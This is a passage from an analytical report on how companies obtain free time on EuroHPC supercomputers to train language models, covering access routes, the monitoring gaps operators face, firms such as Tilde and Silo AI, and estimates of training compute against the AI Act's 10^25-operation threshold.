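Granted estimates the commercial value of a Large Scale allocation at between about $150,000 and more than $15 million. Companies receive these allocations for free, and demand is high. According to a notice in the same call, MareNostrum 5 and the accelerated part of LUMI are closed to new allocations for now.

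EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) sets six cut-off dates a year for the AI in science route, which is open to researchers with or without a grant and allows work on large language models. Reviewers assess excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan, but applications from EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation. A company can use this route if it is in a Horizon Europe project; otherwise it has to use the industrial routes.

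Science gets smaller AI allocations than industry. On a machine with four accelerators per node, such as Leonardo, a scientific allocation of 90,000 node-hours equals 360,000 GPU-hours. Industry's Large Scale maximum in autumn 2025 was more than six times as high. A climate group that needs more can apply through the Regular or Extreme Scale route, but it will wait four to six months for a decision. A start-up can finish a three-month project in that time, though the longer wait allows a more thorough scientific review.

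EuroHPC JU's access policy limits the three industrial routes together to 30% of the Union share, and the AI route for science to 25%. On a machine with a Union share of 50%, the industrial limit would be 15% of the whole machine. The regulation has no such ceiling on free hours for start-ups, so the policy's limit is easier to change. The policy also refers to the "overall" EuroHPC share, which probably means the total across all machines. If so, industrial users could take well over 30% of the Union's time on one computer while scientists used more of another.

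### One start-up, from application to finished model

A hypothetical company in Porto has 20 employees and wants to sell a language model that drafts and checks contracts in Portuguese. An American venture fund owns 40% of it, but under the EU's definition the company would normally still count as an SME.

The company first contacts Portugal's national competence centre, one of more than 30 offices that advise on supercomputing and refer companies to the right factory. Stoehr's *AIF User Journey* describes these centres as the usual first point of contact. The company decides how much to tell the centre's staff about its plans.

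The company then applies for Playground time through EuroHPC JU's online portal. EuroHPC JU now knows the company's name, where it is established, roughly what it wants to do and which machine it wants to use. Because the allocation is so small, EuroHPC JU has little reason to ask for more. It checks that the company is eligible and that the work can run on that machine.

Two working days later the engineers have their accounts. They copy an open 8-billion-parameter model and a collection of contracts to the machine and start testing. Like every other user, they must submit their work to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free. The scheduler records who submitted the job, for which project, how many nodes it used, and when it started and stopped. The computing centre needs these records to deduct the hours from the company's allocation.

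From this point the operator knows precisely how much computing the company uses, but much less about what it is computing. The scheduler's log doesn't include a model's number of parameters or the subject of its training data. Administrators can also see how hard the accelerators are working and how much data moves between them. Hundreds of accelerators under a steady load for weeks would suggest the training of a large model, but some simulations produce a similar pattern. In principle, administrators could open unencrypted files on the machine, but few companies would return if their trade secrets were routinely inspected this way.

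The tests go well, so the company applies through Fast Lane for 40,000 GPU-hours. It gets an answer within four working days and fine-tunes the open model on a much larger set of contracts. The operator now has another short application, another set of job records, and the final report on the Playground project, which should describe what the company achieved.

The fine-tuned model still makes too many mistakes, so the company decides to train its own from scratch. It applies for 600,000 GPU-hours over six months, the equivalent of 137 accelerators running continuously. It chooses Leonardo because MareNostrum 5 and LUMI are closed to new projects. For this application, the company has to persuade expert reviewers, so it describes the planned model, data, method and expected benefits in some detail. The proposal is the operator's best source of information about what the run is for.

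Suppose that after two months the company drops its planned work on contracts and trains a general chatbot instead, using the same number of accelerators for the same number of hours. The job records would look much the same. EuroHPC JU would learn of the change if the company mentioned it in the progress report that Large Scale users submit, or if support staff noticed it while helping with the code.

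When training ends, the company copies the finished parameters to a commercial cloud and sells its service from there. It still owes EuroHPC JU the usual final report and acknowledgement, but it keeps the model and the data to itself. The operator does not see the customers, any later fine-tuning on other computers, or a sale of the whole company to the American fund.

By the end of the project, EuroHPC JU has the applications, reviews and reports, and the computing centre has the job records. Someone could probably match the two to find out whether a scientific computer had trained a large commercial model. This would work best after the training had finished, and only if both sides had kept their records and the company had described its work honestly.

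### What the checks leave out

The Porto company would pass the eligibility check despite its American investor, because EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on the AI Factories, like the regulation, contain no ownership test. The SME test excludes subsidiaries of large foreign companies only because of their size, so a small company with a small foreign owner would pass.

The EU does check ownership elsewhere in the same programme. For the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a European model with at least 400 billion parameters, companies must be both established in the EU and under EU control, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. The winner gets up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year. Bidders for the gigafactories must also file an ownership control declaration, and the *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1*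 (2026) include a form for it. EuroHPC JU could reuse this declaration for Large Scale applicants, though it would hardly be worth the paperwork for a Playground user with 5,000 GPU-hours.

The checks also do little to assess how capable a model might become. The access calls limit the hours per proposal, but neither they nor the regulation limit the size of a training run, and the calls do not require a safety test of the finished model. This matters little for the small Playground and Fast Lane allocations, but more for a project with four million GPU-hours, where EuroHPC JU relies on reviewers who judge proposals on innovation and impact.

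A limit on computing time per proposal is also only a weak limit on the total used to train one model. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can resume it after a crash, and they can also resume it under a new allocation on another machine. A company could train for a year on Leonardo and then continue the run on JUPITER if reviewers approved a second proposal. Each computing centre would have records of only its own part. EuroHPC JU would have both applications and could add up the hours, but someone there would have to recognise that both applications were for the same run.

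## Which companies have trained models on EuroHPC machines

Companies have used EuroHPC machines to develop language models since at least 2023, and several have released the results. None of the finished models described below has more than 34 billion parameters. EuroHPC JU's headline figures combine companies with universities and public bodies, so companies' share of the machines' time is much harder to establish.

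### What the totals leave out

The 145 million node-hours and 2,334 projects that Wood reported in October 2025 cover every kind of user. Axner presented the same figures in January 2026, when they were about three months old. The industrial AI routes only opened in April 2025, so the totals include at most about half a year of use through them.

Nobody can convert the total into GPU-hours either. Axner counts 15,597 nodes with ordinary processors and 7,869 with accelerators on the machines then running. An hour on either kind adds one node-hour, although the accelerator nodes do far more AI arithmetic. The average project received about 62,000 node-hours, which could have been used to run a fluid simulation on ordinary processors or to train a fairly large model.

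EuroHPC JU also publishes a notice for individual awards, with the hours, the machine, the period and the lead investigator's employer. Adding up the notices that name a company would give a rough total for industry, but it would run into several problems:

- The field for the "company" also contains research institutes. EuroHPC JU's *EuroDistil-Compact*, for example, lists Fraunhofer IAIS there, a German research institute that received 80,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5.
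- The notices give no access mode, and the mode would be a poor guide anyway. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* describes a research consortium that obtained 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo through Large Scale, the route meant mainly for industry.
- GPU-hours on LUMI are ambiguous. Each of its AMD accelerators contains two computing dies, so a node has four GPUs or eight, depending on who is counting. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes early language models for Finnish, uses the higher count.

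Industrial hours are also difficult to compare across years. According to *Compute for Good*, a September 2024 study, EuroHPC JU approved its first access mode for AI in December 2023 and set aside up to 20% of total time on suitable machines for it. Companies and public bodies shared that mode until the industrial routes opened, so an increase in "industrial" hours in 2025 could partly reflect the new categories.

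The host states' share is a much larger omission. *LEONARDO* (2023) puts it at half of the Leonardo machine, and the Italian computing centre CINECA allocates that half through its own national programme. On Karolina the share is 65%. A company that gets its hours from a national programme does not need a EuroHPC award, so even a complete count of EuroHPC awards would miss it.

The award notices show only what EuroHPC JU granted, not how companies used it. A company may finish early, fail to get its software working or use much of its allocation for tests.

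EuroHPC JU's annual activity report is its fullest yearly account. The 2025 report appeared on 30 June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Publications*. Better figures on the AI Factories may follow. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-JU-EUROHPC-2026-COAIF-03* describes a 2026 funding call under which the successful applicant must identify and collect common performance indicators, which suggests that the factories did not yet have a shared set.

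Outside scrutiny has been limited. An interim evaluation for the European Commission, cited by the Council of the EU, found EuroHPC JU "particularly effective" at building infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to it. That finding doesn't show how much computing time industry used. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticised weak coordination and monitoring of AI investment, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. The court's *2026+ Work Programme* includes a special report, due in 2027, on whether EU-funded supercomputing and related technologies effectively support the growth of the European AI industry. The auditors will presumably need to know which companies used the machines, and for how long.

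### The companies and their models

Individual cases are better documented than the totals. The table lists the main ones, with the amount of training data given in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

| Company | Machine | Computing time | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, France | Leonardo, alongside a commercial cloud | Not given | 7 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 licence |
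| Silo AI, Finland | LUMI | About 66 days of training | 34 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Open weights |
| Tilde, Latvia | LUMI | 2 million GPU-hours granted | 30 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Open weights |
| Lingua Custodia (now Dragon LLM), France | Leonardo, JUPITER | 2 million GPU-hours granted in 2024 | First model 3.6 billion parameters | Prize terms: open licence or published findings |
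| Engineering, Italy | Leonardo | 300,000 node-hours granted | Medium-sized model, planned | Open weights, planned |
| PagoPA, Italy | LUMI | 100,000 node-hours granted | 3 to 7 billion parameters, planned | Open source, planned |
| EUROPA consortium, led by Domyn, Italy | Several | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC computing for a year | Over 400 billion parameters, planned | Open source, planned |

"Open weights" means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, though the developer may not have published the training data or code.

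### The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024

The Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023, two months after von der Leyen promised start-ups access to the machines. Only SMEs applying alone could enter, according to the organisers' page, AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that four of the 94 proposals won. The winners were Lingua Custodia, which processes financial documents; Textgain, a Belgian company that analyses hate speech; and two language technology companies, Tilde and Portugal's Unbabel.

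Each winner received €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours, and had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. At a market price of €2 per GPU-hour, the computing time was worth €4 million. According to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade and investment agency, winners had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings. The general rules for SMEs require neither. A winner could still keep its model private by publishing its findings, or release the model under the open licence and charge commercial users.

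Tilde met the size requirement exactly. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, which the company trained on 768 of LUMI's accelerators. Most large models are trained mainly on English, but Tilde repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. It used the languages in equal proportions at the beginning and end of training, and closer to their natural proportions in between. In human evaluations, the model made up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words than Google's Gemma 2 in some smaller languages.

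Tilde's training run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, three quarters of the prize, so the award total would overstate the run by a third. Tilde may have used the remaining half million hours for tests or left them unused. The run lasted about 81 days if the company counted each accelerator as one GPU, or about 41 if it counted each accelerator's two dies separately.

*TildeOpen LLM* is a research contribution because other developers can copy the training method and download the model. The model is also useful to Tilde, which sells language technology. Classifying Tilde's computing hours as only science or only product development would therefore be incomplete.

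Lingua Custodia changed its name to Dragon LLM and developed a new model design on Leonardo and JUPITER, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. The first model had 3.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of the size the competition required, and larger versions were to follow. The Commission says the design matches leading models with a third of the computing power and serves twice as many users on the same hardware. The hardware saving would matter most to a company running the model for customers.

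Multiverse Computing, a Spanish start-up, received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5, though it was not among the four main winners. It planned to train a language model from scratch with quantum-inspired methods, which use mathematics from quantum physics. According to CORDIS, its chief executive, Enrique Lizaso Olmos, promised faster training, smaller datasets and lower operating costs.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026

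The second competition offered one large prize to a consortium instead of four smaller ones to individual SMEs. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, a private-sector organisation had to lead the consortium, though academic partners could join. Applicants needed experience developing models with over 100 billion parameters, which ruled out nearly all start-ups like those that won in 2024.

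The 400-billion-parameter threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because EuroHPC JU (2026) asked for capacity "equivalent to" that size and recommended efficient designs such as a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announces an open-source model meant to cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". The consortium has not yet shown that it can meet these goals.

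The Commission did not express the prize in GPU-hours, but it can be roughly estimated. Axner counted 30,324 accelerators in operation in January 2026 and another 27,104 about to enter service. Using 2.5% of them for a year would provide about 12.6 million GPU-hours, 1.5 times what the four winners of 2024 received together. If the percentage applies only to the Union share, the prize would be roughly half that size. Most of the additional accelerators are also faster than those on LUMI and Leonardo, so the difference in useful computing is larger than the difference in GPU-hours.

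### Mistral and the larger Italian companies

Mistral AI, the French developer, is the best-known company with a link to Leonardo, but there is little evidence of what it did there. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) thanks the EuroHPC team and Leonardo's operators for "their resources and help", and CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help with Mistral's cluster. It does not give the number of computing hours or a breakdown of the work between Leonardo and the cluster. Mistral may have trained the final model on Leonardo, or only run experiments there.

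The paper appeared in October 2023, before the first Grand Challenge and before EuroHPC JU had an access mode for AI. A commercial AI developer was therefore already using Leonardo under the older rules.

Mistral later relied on commercial computing. In CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, co-founder Timothée Lacroix says Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure". He probably means recent models, which would be consistent with the 2023 acknowledgement, but the remark still counts against describing Mistral as a company built on public supercomputers.

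Engineering, an Italian IT services group, has far too many employees to be an SME, but it received 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo over two months from October 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty*. With four accelerators per node, this is 1.2 million GPU-hours, or about 820 accelerators running continuously. The company planned to train a medium-sized mixture-of-experts model for Italian and other European languages. The notice does not state whether Engineering paid or qualified for free time through an EU-funded project, which determines whether its hours count as commercial under EuroHPC law.

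PagoPA, the company that runs Italy's public payments platform, had a year's access to LUMI from December 2025. EuroHPC JU's *An open source brain inspired LLM for public sector* describes its plan to combine a small language model with a separate store of facts, so that public administrations could rely more on the model's answers. Because a company is running the project for the public sector, it could reasonably be classified as either commercial or public-sector use.

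Many companies have worked on a smaller scale. NewMind AI, a Turkish firm, used Karolina to develop tools for lawyers, and one of its researchers won a best-paper award for the work in 2025, according to IT4Innovations. CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre, reports that 18 SMEs and start-ups have completed generative AI projects under FFplus, an EU scheme that helps small firms use supercomputers.

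Some of the largest allocations for language models have gone to projects led by researchers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* records 2.2 million node-hours (about 8.8 million GPU-hours) on MareNostrum 5 for a German and Swedish project. That is more than the hours awarded to all four Grand Challenge winners in 2024. The project's stated aim was a free model for commercial and non-commercial users. A limit on companies' hours would not have applied to it, even though companies could have built products on the model.

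### Silo AI, LUMI and AMD

Silo AI, a Finnish company that developed AI for business customers, trained Poro 34B on LUMI with academic researchers. The model is for Finnish, English and computer code. In 2024 AMD, the American chipmaker that had supplied LUMI's accelerators, bought Silo AI for about $665 million.

The work can reasonably be called research. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) examines whether training on several languages can improve a model's performance in a language with little text of its own, such as Finnish. The developers published their methods and released the model. Training on the trillion tokens would have taken about 66 days at the reported speed of 174,378 tokens per second.

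The Poro developers' decision to train the model for longer than usual shows more interest in practical use. A rule of thumb from earlier research puts the best amount of data for a model of this size, given a fixed training budget, at around 700 billion tokens, but they deliberately used a trillion. The extra training costs more at first, but the model gives better answers for its size and is cheaper to run than a larger model of similar quality. This helps any heavy user, including a university or public office that downloads the model as well as a company with customers, so it does not prove a commercial motive.

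The software may have been more valuable to AMD than the model. Most open training software was written for Nvidia's chips, so the developers used a version with its core routines converted for AMD's. *FinGPT* had already used related software on up to 1,536 of LUMI's GPUs, by the higher count. AMD also had a direct interest in showing that large models could run on its accelerators. *OLMo* (2024) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. It credits a partnership with AMD and CSC, the Finnish centre that operates LUMI, for the institute's access to the machine.

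Judged by its results, the computing time was therefore used for research. This use also fits the ordinary meaning of innovation, though Silo AI might not have qualified for the free time that EuroHPC law gives SMEs for innovation. The company had about 300 employees when AMD bought it, which is over the SME limit, but it may not have exceeded the limit long enough to lose SME status.

The subsidy mostly took the form of experience gained by Silo AI's staff. Anyone could download Poro, but to get a team that had trained a large model on AMD chips, AMD had to buy the company or hire its staff. Part of that team's experience came from working on a publicly funded machine. Articles 16 to 18 of the EuroHPC regulation give the public no share in the proceeds of such a sale. This does not make the original grant improper, since researchers regularly take skills from public laboratories to private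 employers, and LUMI's other users also benefited from the software work.

Silo AI remained linked to European public computing after the sale. AI Sweden lists "AMD Silo AI" as co-lead of OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open European language models with universities, computing centres and companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn. In December 2025 the project obtained over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to receive strategic access at several EuroHPC centres.

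An AMD subsidiary cannot be an SME, but OpenEuroLLM has funding from the EU's Digital Europe programme, so its partners can use EuroHPC machines free of charge whatever their size. A rule that treated publicly funded research as scientific would therefore cover all 10 million hours, including any that AMD's staff used.

### Complaints about access

Scientists and AI companies compete for the same fixed number of computing hours. The waiting times show the scientists' grievance most clearly, since a large simulation project waits months while a company using Fast Lane waits days. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation to a space-sector audience, describes the AI routes as a way to "prioritise AI innovators".

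Large training runs increase competition for computing time. If OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU-hours were all on nodes with four accelerators, they would equal about 2.5 million node-hours, as much as 40 average EuroHPC projects. A simulation group may have to wait even if the project that took the time was partly academic.

Such runs are also difficult for the operator. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Swiss national computing centre trained an open language model called Apertus. Its machine, Alps, is outside the EuroHPC network but has a similar mix of users. The main run took over 6 million GPU-hours in roughly three months, an average of about 2,700 GPUs. A fault in one part can stop the entire run, so the centre had to make a system built for many kinds of science much more resilient. Other centres can reuse its methods,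 but their other users would still have to share the remaining capacity during a run of this size.

EuroHPC JU has responded to scientists partly by saying that the long wait applies only to big projects. Researchers can get time for benchmarking or developing code within two weeks of a monthly cut-off date. EuroHPC JU also expects the new AI Factory machines to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. Because the law reserves these machines primarily for AI, the increase will help climate modellers and other simulation users less directly, but it should still help them if companies move to the new machines and free up the old ones.

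The company Engineering had nearly used up an earlier allocation on Leonardo when it applied for more computing time. It wanted to move to MareNostrum 5, which had newer Nvidia accelerators, but was awarded time on Leonardo again. A cloud customer could have rented the chips it preferred if it could pay for them.

Software is another obstacle, especially on LUMI. A start-up may have to adapt and test programs written for Nvidia's chips before it can use its free hours, and the allocation period keeps running in the meantime. The Poro developers managed this, but they had experienced academic partners and earlier work on LUMI to build on.

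Delays can matter more than price to a company in a hurry. Lacroix estimated that without infrastructure like CoreWeave's, Mistral would have lost "at least a few months". He said this as a satisfied customer in CoreWeave's publicity, and he did not single out EuroHPC. Still, Mistral had used both public and commercial computing, and it chose to pay for the commercial kind.

The operators reply that access has become much quicker. EuroHPC JU (2025) told companies at the Web Summit technology conference that they could start "within just a few days" through Playground and Fast Lane. EPICURE, a European support project, has also opened a portal where users can compare the machines and find technical help.

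These measures are more useful to a company that wants to test or fine-tune a model than to one that wants to train its own from scratch. Fast Lane provides at most 50,000 GPU-hours, and Tilde needed thirty times that to train a model with 30 billion parameters.

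## How large a model the machines could train

JUPITER could train a far larger model than any company has trained on EuroHPC machines. If the whole machine worked on one model for 90 days, it could carry out about 7.5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly 200 times as many as Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model needed. However, the largest grants that companies can apply for provide only a small fraction of that computation.

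### Three ways to state a machine's speed

The accelerated part of JUPITER, the Booster, has about 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia chips each. Each chip joins an ordinary 72-core processor to an H100 GPU with 132 processing blocks and 96 gigabytes of memory (von St. Vieth 2025, *JUPITER*). TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists 4,801,344 cores, which is 23,536 chips if each counts as 204 cores (72 + 132).

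People describe the speed of this machine in three ways, and the numbers differ widely.

| Measure | Precision of the numbers | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 speed | 64-bit | 1.0 exaflop per second measured, 1.23 at peak |
| AI speed | 16-bit | About 24 exaflops per second at peak |
| AI speed | 8-bit | More than 40 exaflops per second |
| H100-equivalents | A weighted mix, from 32-bit down to 4-bit | About 24,000 |

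The 16-bit figure follows from the number of chips, because an H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at that precision. The 8-bit figure comes from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025), which operates the machine. Other published figures for AI speed are much higher. heise online's *Jupiter Booster* reports a projection of more than 70 "AI exaflops", and ParTec, which helped build JUPITER, gives a theoretical 8-bit speed of more than 90 exaflops. ParTec's figure probably includes a feature of Nvidia's chips that doubles their speed when half the numbers in a network are zeros in a fixed pattern. Developers rarely train large models that way, so Jülich's lower figure is more useful.

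JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed, but it is much smaller than the largest commercial AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that a data centre used by Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 29 times as many as JUPITER. JUPITER ranks so high partly because the TOP500 includes only machines whose owners submit a result, and AI companies seldom do. Another reason is that some newer AI chips have very little 64-bit hardware. Nvidia's B300 does about three times the AI work of an H100, but Nvidia rates it at only a little over 10^12 operations per second at 64 bits. About 8,000 B300s would match JUPITER in H100-equivalents but reach only roughly 1% of its 64-bit speed.

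LineShine, a Chinese machine without accelerators, has the opposite profile. It took first place in June 2026 with 2.2 exaflops at 64 bits, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On a related test that allows less precise arithmetic, it reached 7.9 exaflops and came fourth. El Capitan, an American machine with AMD accelerators, was slower at 64 bits but reached 16.7 exaflops on the second test. Neither test involves training a neural network, but the second better indicates how well a machine would train one.

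### How the gigafactory tender counts H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much that a simple count of accelerators is not very informative. Bidders for the AI gigafactories may offer any suitable chip, so EuroHPC JU needed a common unit, and Annex 6 of EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out how to calculate it. The calculation starts with a separate score for each numerical precision:

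P = 1 / (1 / (I × BW / f) + 1 / C)

C is the chip's arithmetic speed at that precision, and BW is how many bytes per second it can fetch from its main memory. I is the number of operations per byte, which the annex fixes at 0.125 for 32-bit numbers, 0.25 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 1 for 4-bit. The factor f is normally 0.001.

The term I × BW / f is the arithmetic speed that the memory could keep supplied with data. The formula combines it with C so that the score is always lower than either. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory scores lower as a result, which is reasonable because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The annex describes f as the 0.1% of memory bandwidth that contributes to sustained speed, which is odd because dividing by 0.001 multiplies the bandwidth by a thousand. Dividing by f amounts to assuming that a chip reuses each piece of data many times before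 fetching the next.

The annex then adds up the scores with fixed weights of 5% for 32-bit arithmetic, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit. Dividing the total by 501.08, the total for an H100, gives the number of H100-equivalents per chip.

Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 give almost exactly this baseline. At 16 bits, the memory term is 0.25 × 3.35 / 0.001 = 837.5 trillion operations per second and the arithmetic speed is 989 trillion, which gives a score of 453. The same steps give 907 at 8 bits and 58 at 32 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so its 4-bit score is zero. The weighted total is 0.05 × 58 + 0.35 × 453 + 0.375 × 907, or about 502.

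The table shows some of the scores that EuroHPC JU lists, with the number of chips needed to match 24,000 H100s.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed to match 24,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 24,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 10,300 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.02 | 7,900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 7,500 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 7,200 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 3,500 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 7.26 | 3,300 |

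A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the scale of the larger gigafactories, could consist of fewer than 14,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. A production cap would affect such a site very differently depending on whether the cap counted chips or H100-equivalents.

EuroHPC JU estimates that JUPITER is equivalent to around 24,000 H100s, apparently by counting each of its GPUs as one. EuroHPC JU's own formula would give slightly more, because JUPITER's GPUs can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, according to The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany's Exascale "Jupiter" Supercomputer*, compared with 3.35 for a standard H100. If the other specifications are equal, each GPU would count as about 1.10 H100s and the whole machine as about 25,800. The estimates below use 24,000 because the difference is too small to matter for them.

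The unit is an imperfect measure of training capacity. It favours newer chips because more than a fifth of its weight goes to 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. A B200 counts as 3.2 H100s but is about 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents made up of B200s would therefore train at 16 bits about as fast as 71,000 H100s. The formula also leaves out the network between chips, which large training runs depend on. It gives no weight to 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor measure of a machine's value to climate scientists.

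Alice Recoque, the French machine due in 2027, is hard to place on this scale. It will be Europe's second exascale system, but "exascale" describes only its 64-bit speed. AMD has announced that its MI430X accelerator will power the machine, but the tender's list does not include that chip. The two AMD chips on the list differ almost threefold, so an estimate based on them would be very rough.

### From chips to a training run

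The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission (2025) recommends this calculation in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, and accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

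For JUPITER, the calculation uses 24,000 chips, 10^15 operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%:

- Each second, the machine performs 24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^18 operations.
- In a day of 86,400 seconds, it performs 8.3 × 10^23.
- It reaches 10^25 operations after about 12 days.
- In 90 days, it performs 7.5 × 10^25.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^25 in about three days and 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days.

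By the same formula, a company that receives 50,000 GPU-hours, the Fast Lane maximum, can perform 50,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^22 operations on H100s. The older accelerators in Leonardo would do roughly a third as much in the same number of hours.

Another formula in the Commission's guidelines relates these totals to model size. The number of operations needed to train a standard language model is about 6 × parameters × tokens. With about 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb behind the recommended amount of data for Poro 34B, this becomes 120 × parameters². The table applies this formula to several amounts of computing on H100-class chips.

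| Computing time | Operations | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground grant, 5,000 GPU-hours | 7.2 × 10^21 | 8 billion | 0.15 trillion |
| Fast Lane maximum, 50,000 GPU-hours | 7.2 × 10^22 | 24 billion | 0.5 trillion |
| Year-long Large Scale project on MareNostrum 5, 4.07 million GPU-hours | 5.9 × 10^24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion |
| All of JUPITER for 90 days | 7.5 × 10^25 | 790 billion | 16 trillion |
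| 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion |

Developers often choose a smaller model and more data, as the Poro developers did. One of the Commission's examples has only 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. This took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, almost exactly the amount one Fast Lane grant provides. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters than the table suggests.

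Even so, EuroHPC JU was very optimistic when it told the space sector that gigafactories would handle models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Training a standard model with 100 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would need 1.2 × 10^30 operations, which would take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents about 950 years. The site could train a model of that total size in three months only if the model used 1% or 2% of its parameters for each token.

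Training at lower precision would shorten some of these times, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so JUPITER could reach 10^25 operations in about six days if a developer trained entirely at 8 bits with the same utilisation. In practice the gain is smaller, because developers usually keep the more sensitive steps at higher precision.

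### The AI Act threshold and the leading models of 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Such a model counts as one with systemic risk. The threshold does not prohibit the model, but its developer has extra duties, including reporting serious incidents. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A model trained with a single Fast Lane grant would fall just below that lower figure.

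JUPITER could cross the 10^25-operation threshold in under two weeks, but a company with a EuroHPC grant would probably stay below it. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million GPU-hours, but the largest year-long company project on MareNostrum 5 would get 4.07 million. A second grant of the same size could take the model over the threshold, because the law counts cumulative training. The Commission's guidelines count later fine-tuning and most computing used to generate private training data, but not failed experiments or safety tests.

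Research projects can get closer to the threshold than companies. EuroLingua GPT's 8.8 million GPU-hours would have been enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations if the project had used them all to train one model. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge prize would allow about 1.8 × 10^25 if the average chip matched an H100, or half that if the prize covers only the Union share. The larger amount would be enough to train a dense 400-billion-parameter model on about 7.5 trillion tokens. EUROPA, the winning consortium, could therefore train a model of the promised size, but with much less computing power than the developers it hopes to rival.

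Training the leading models has taken far more than 10^25 operations. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both figures are uncertain because developers publish few details of their training, and the second is one forum author's estimate. The table shows how long training would take at sites of different sizes, assuming 40% utilisation.

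| Training run | JUPITER | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 700,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act threshold, 10^25 | 12 days | 3 days | 10 hours |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 20 months | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| Leading model of 2026, 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.3 years | 1 year | 8 weeks |

JUPITER's times in the last two rows are too long to be practical. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. In nine months, the whole of JUPITER could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, less than half the number used to train Grok 4.

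The gap is also growing, because the computing used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI found that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A 90-day run on JUPITER would fall slightly short of 10^26 operations.

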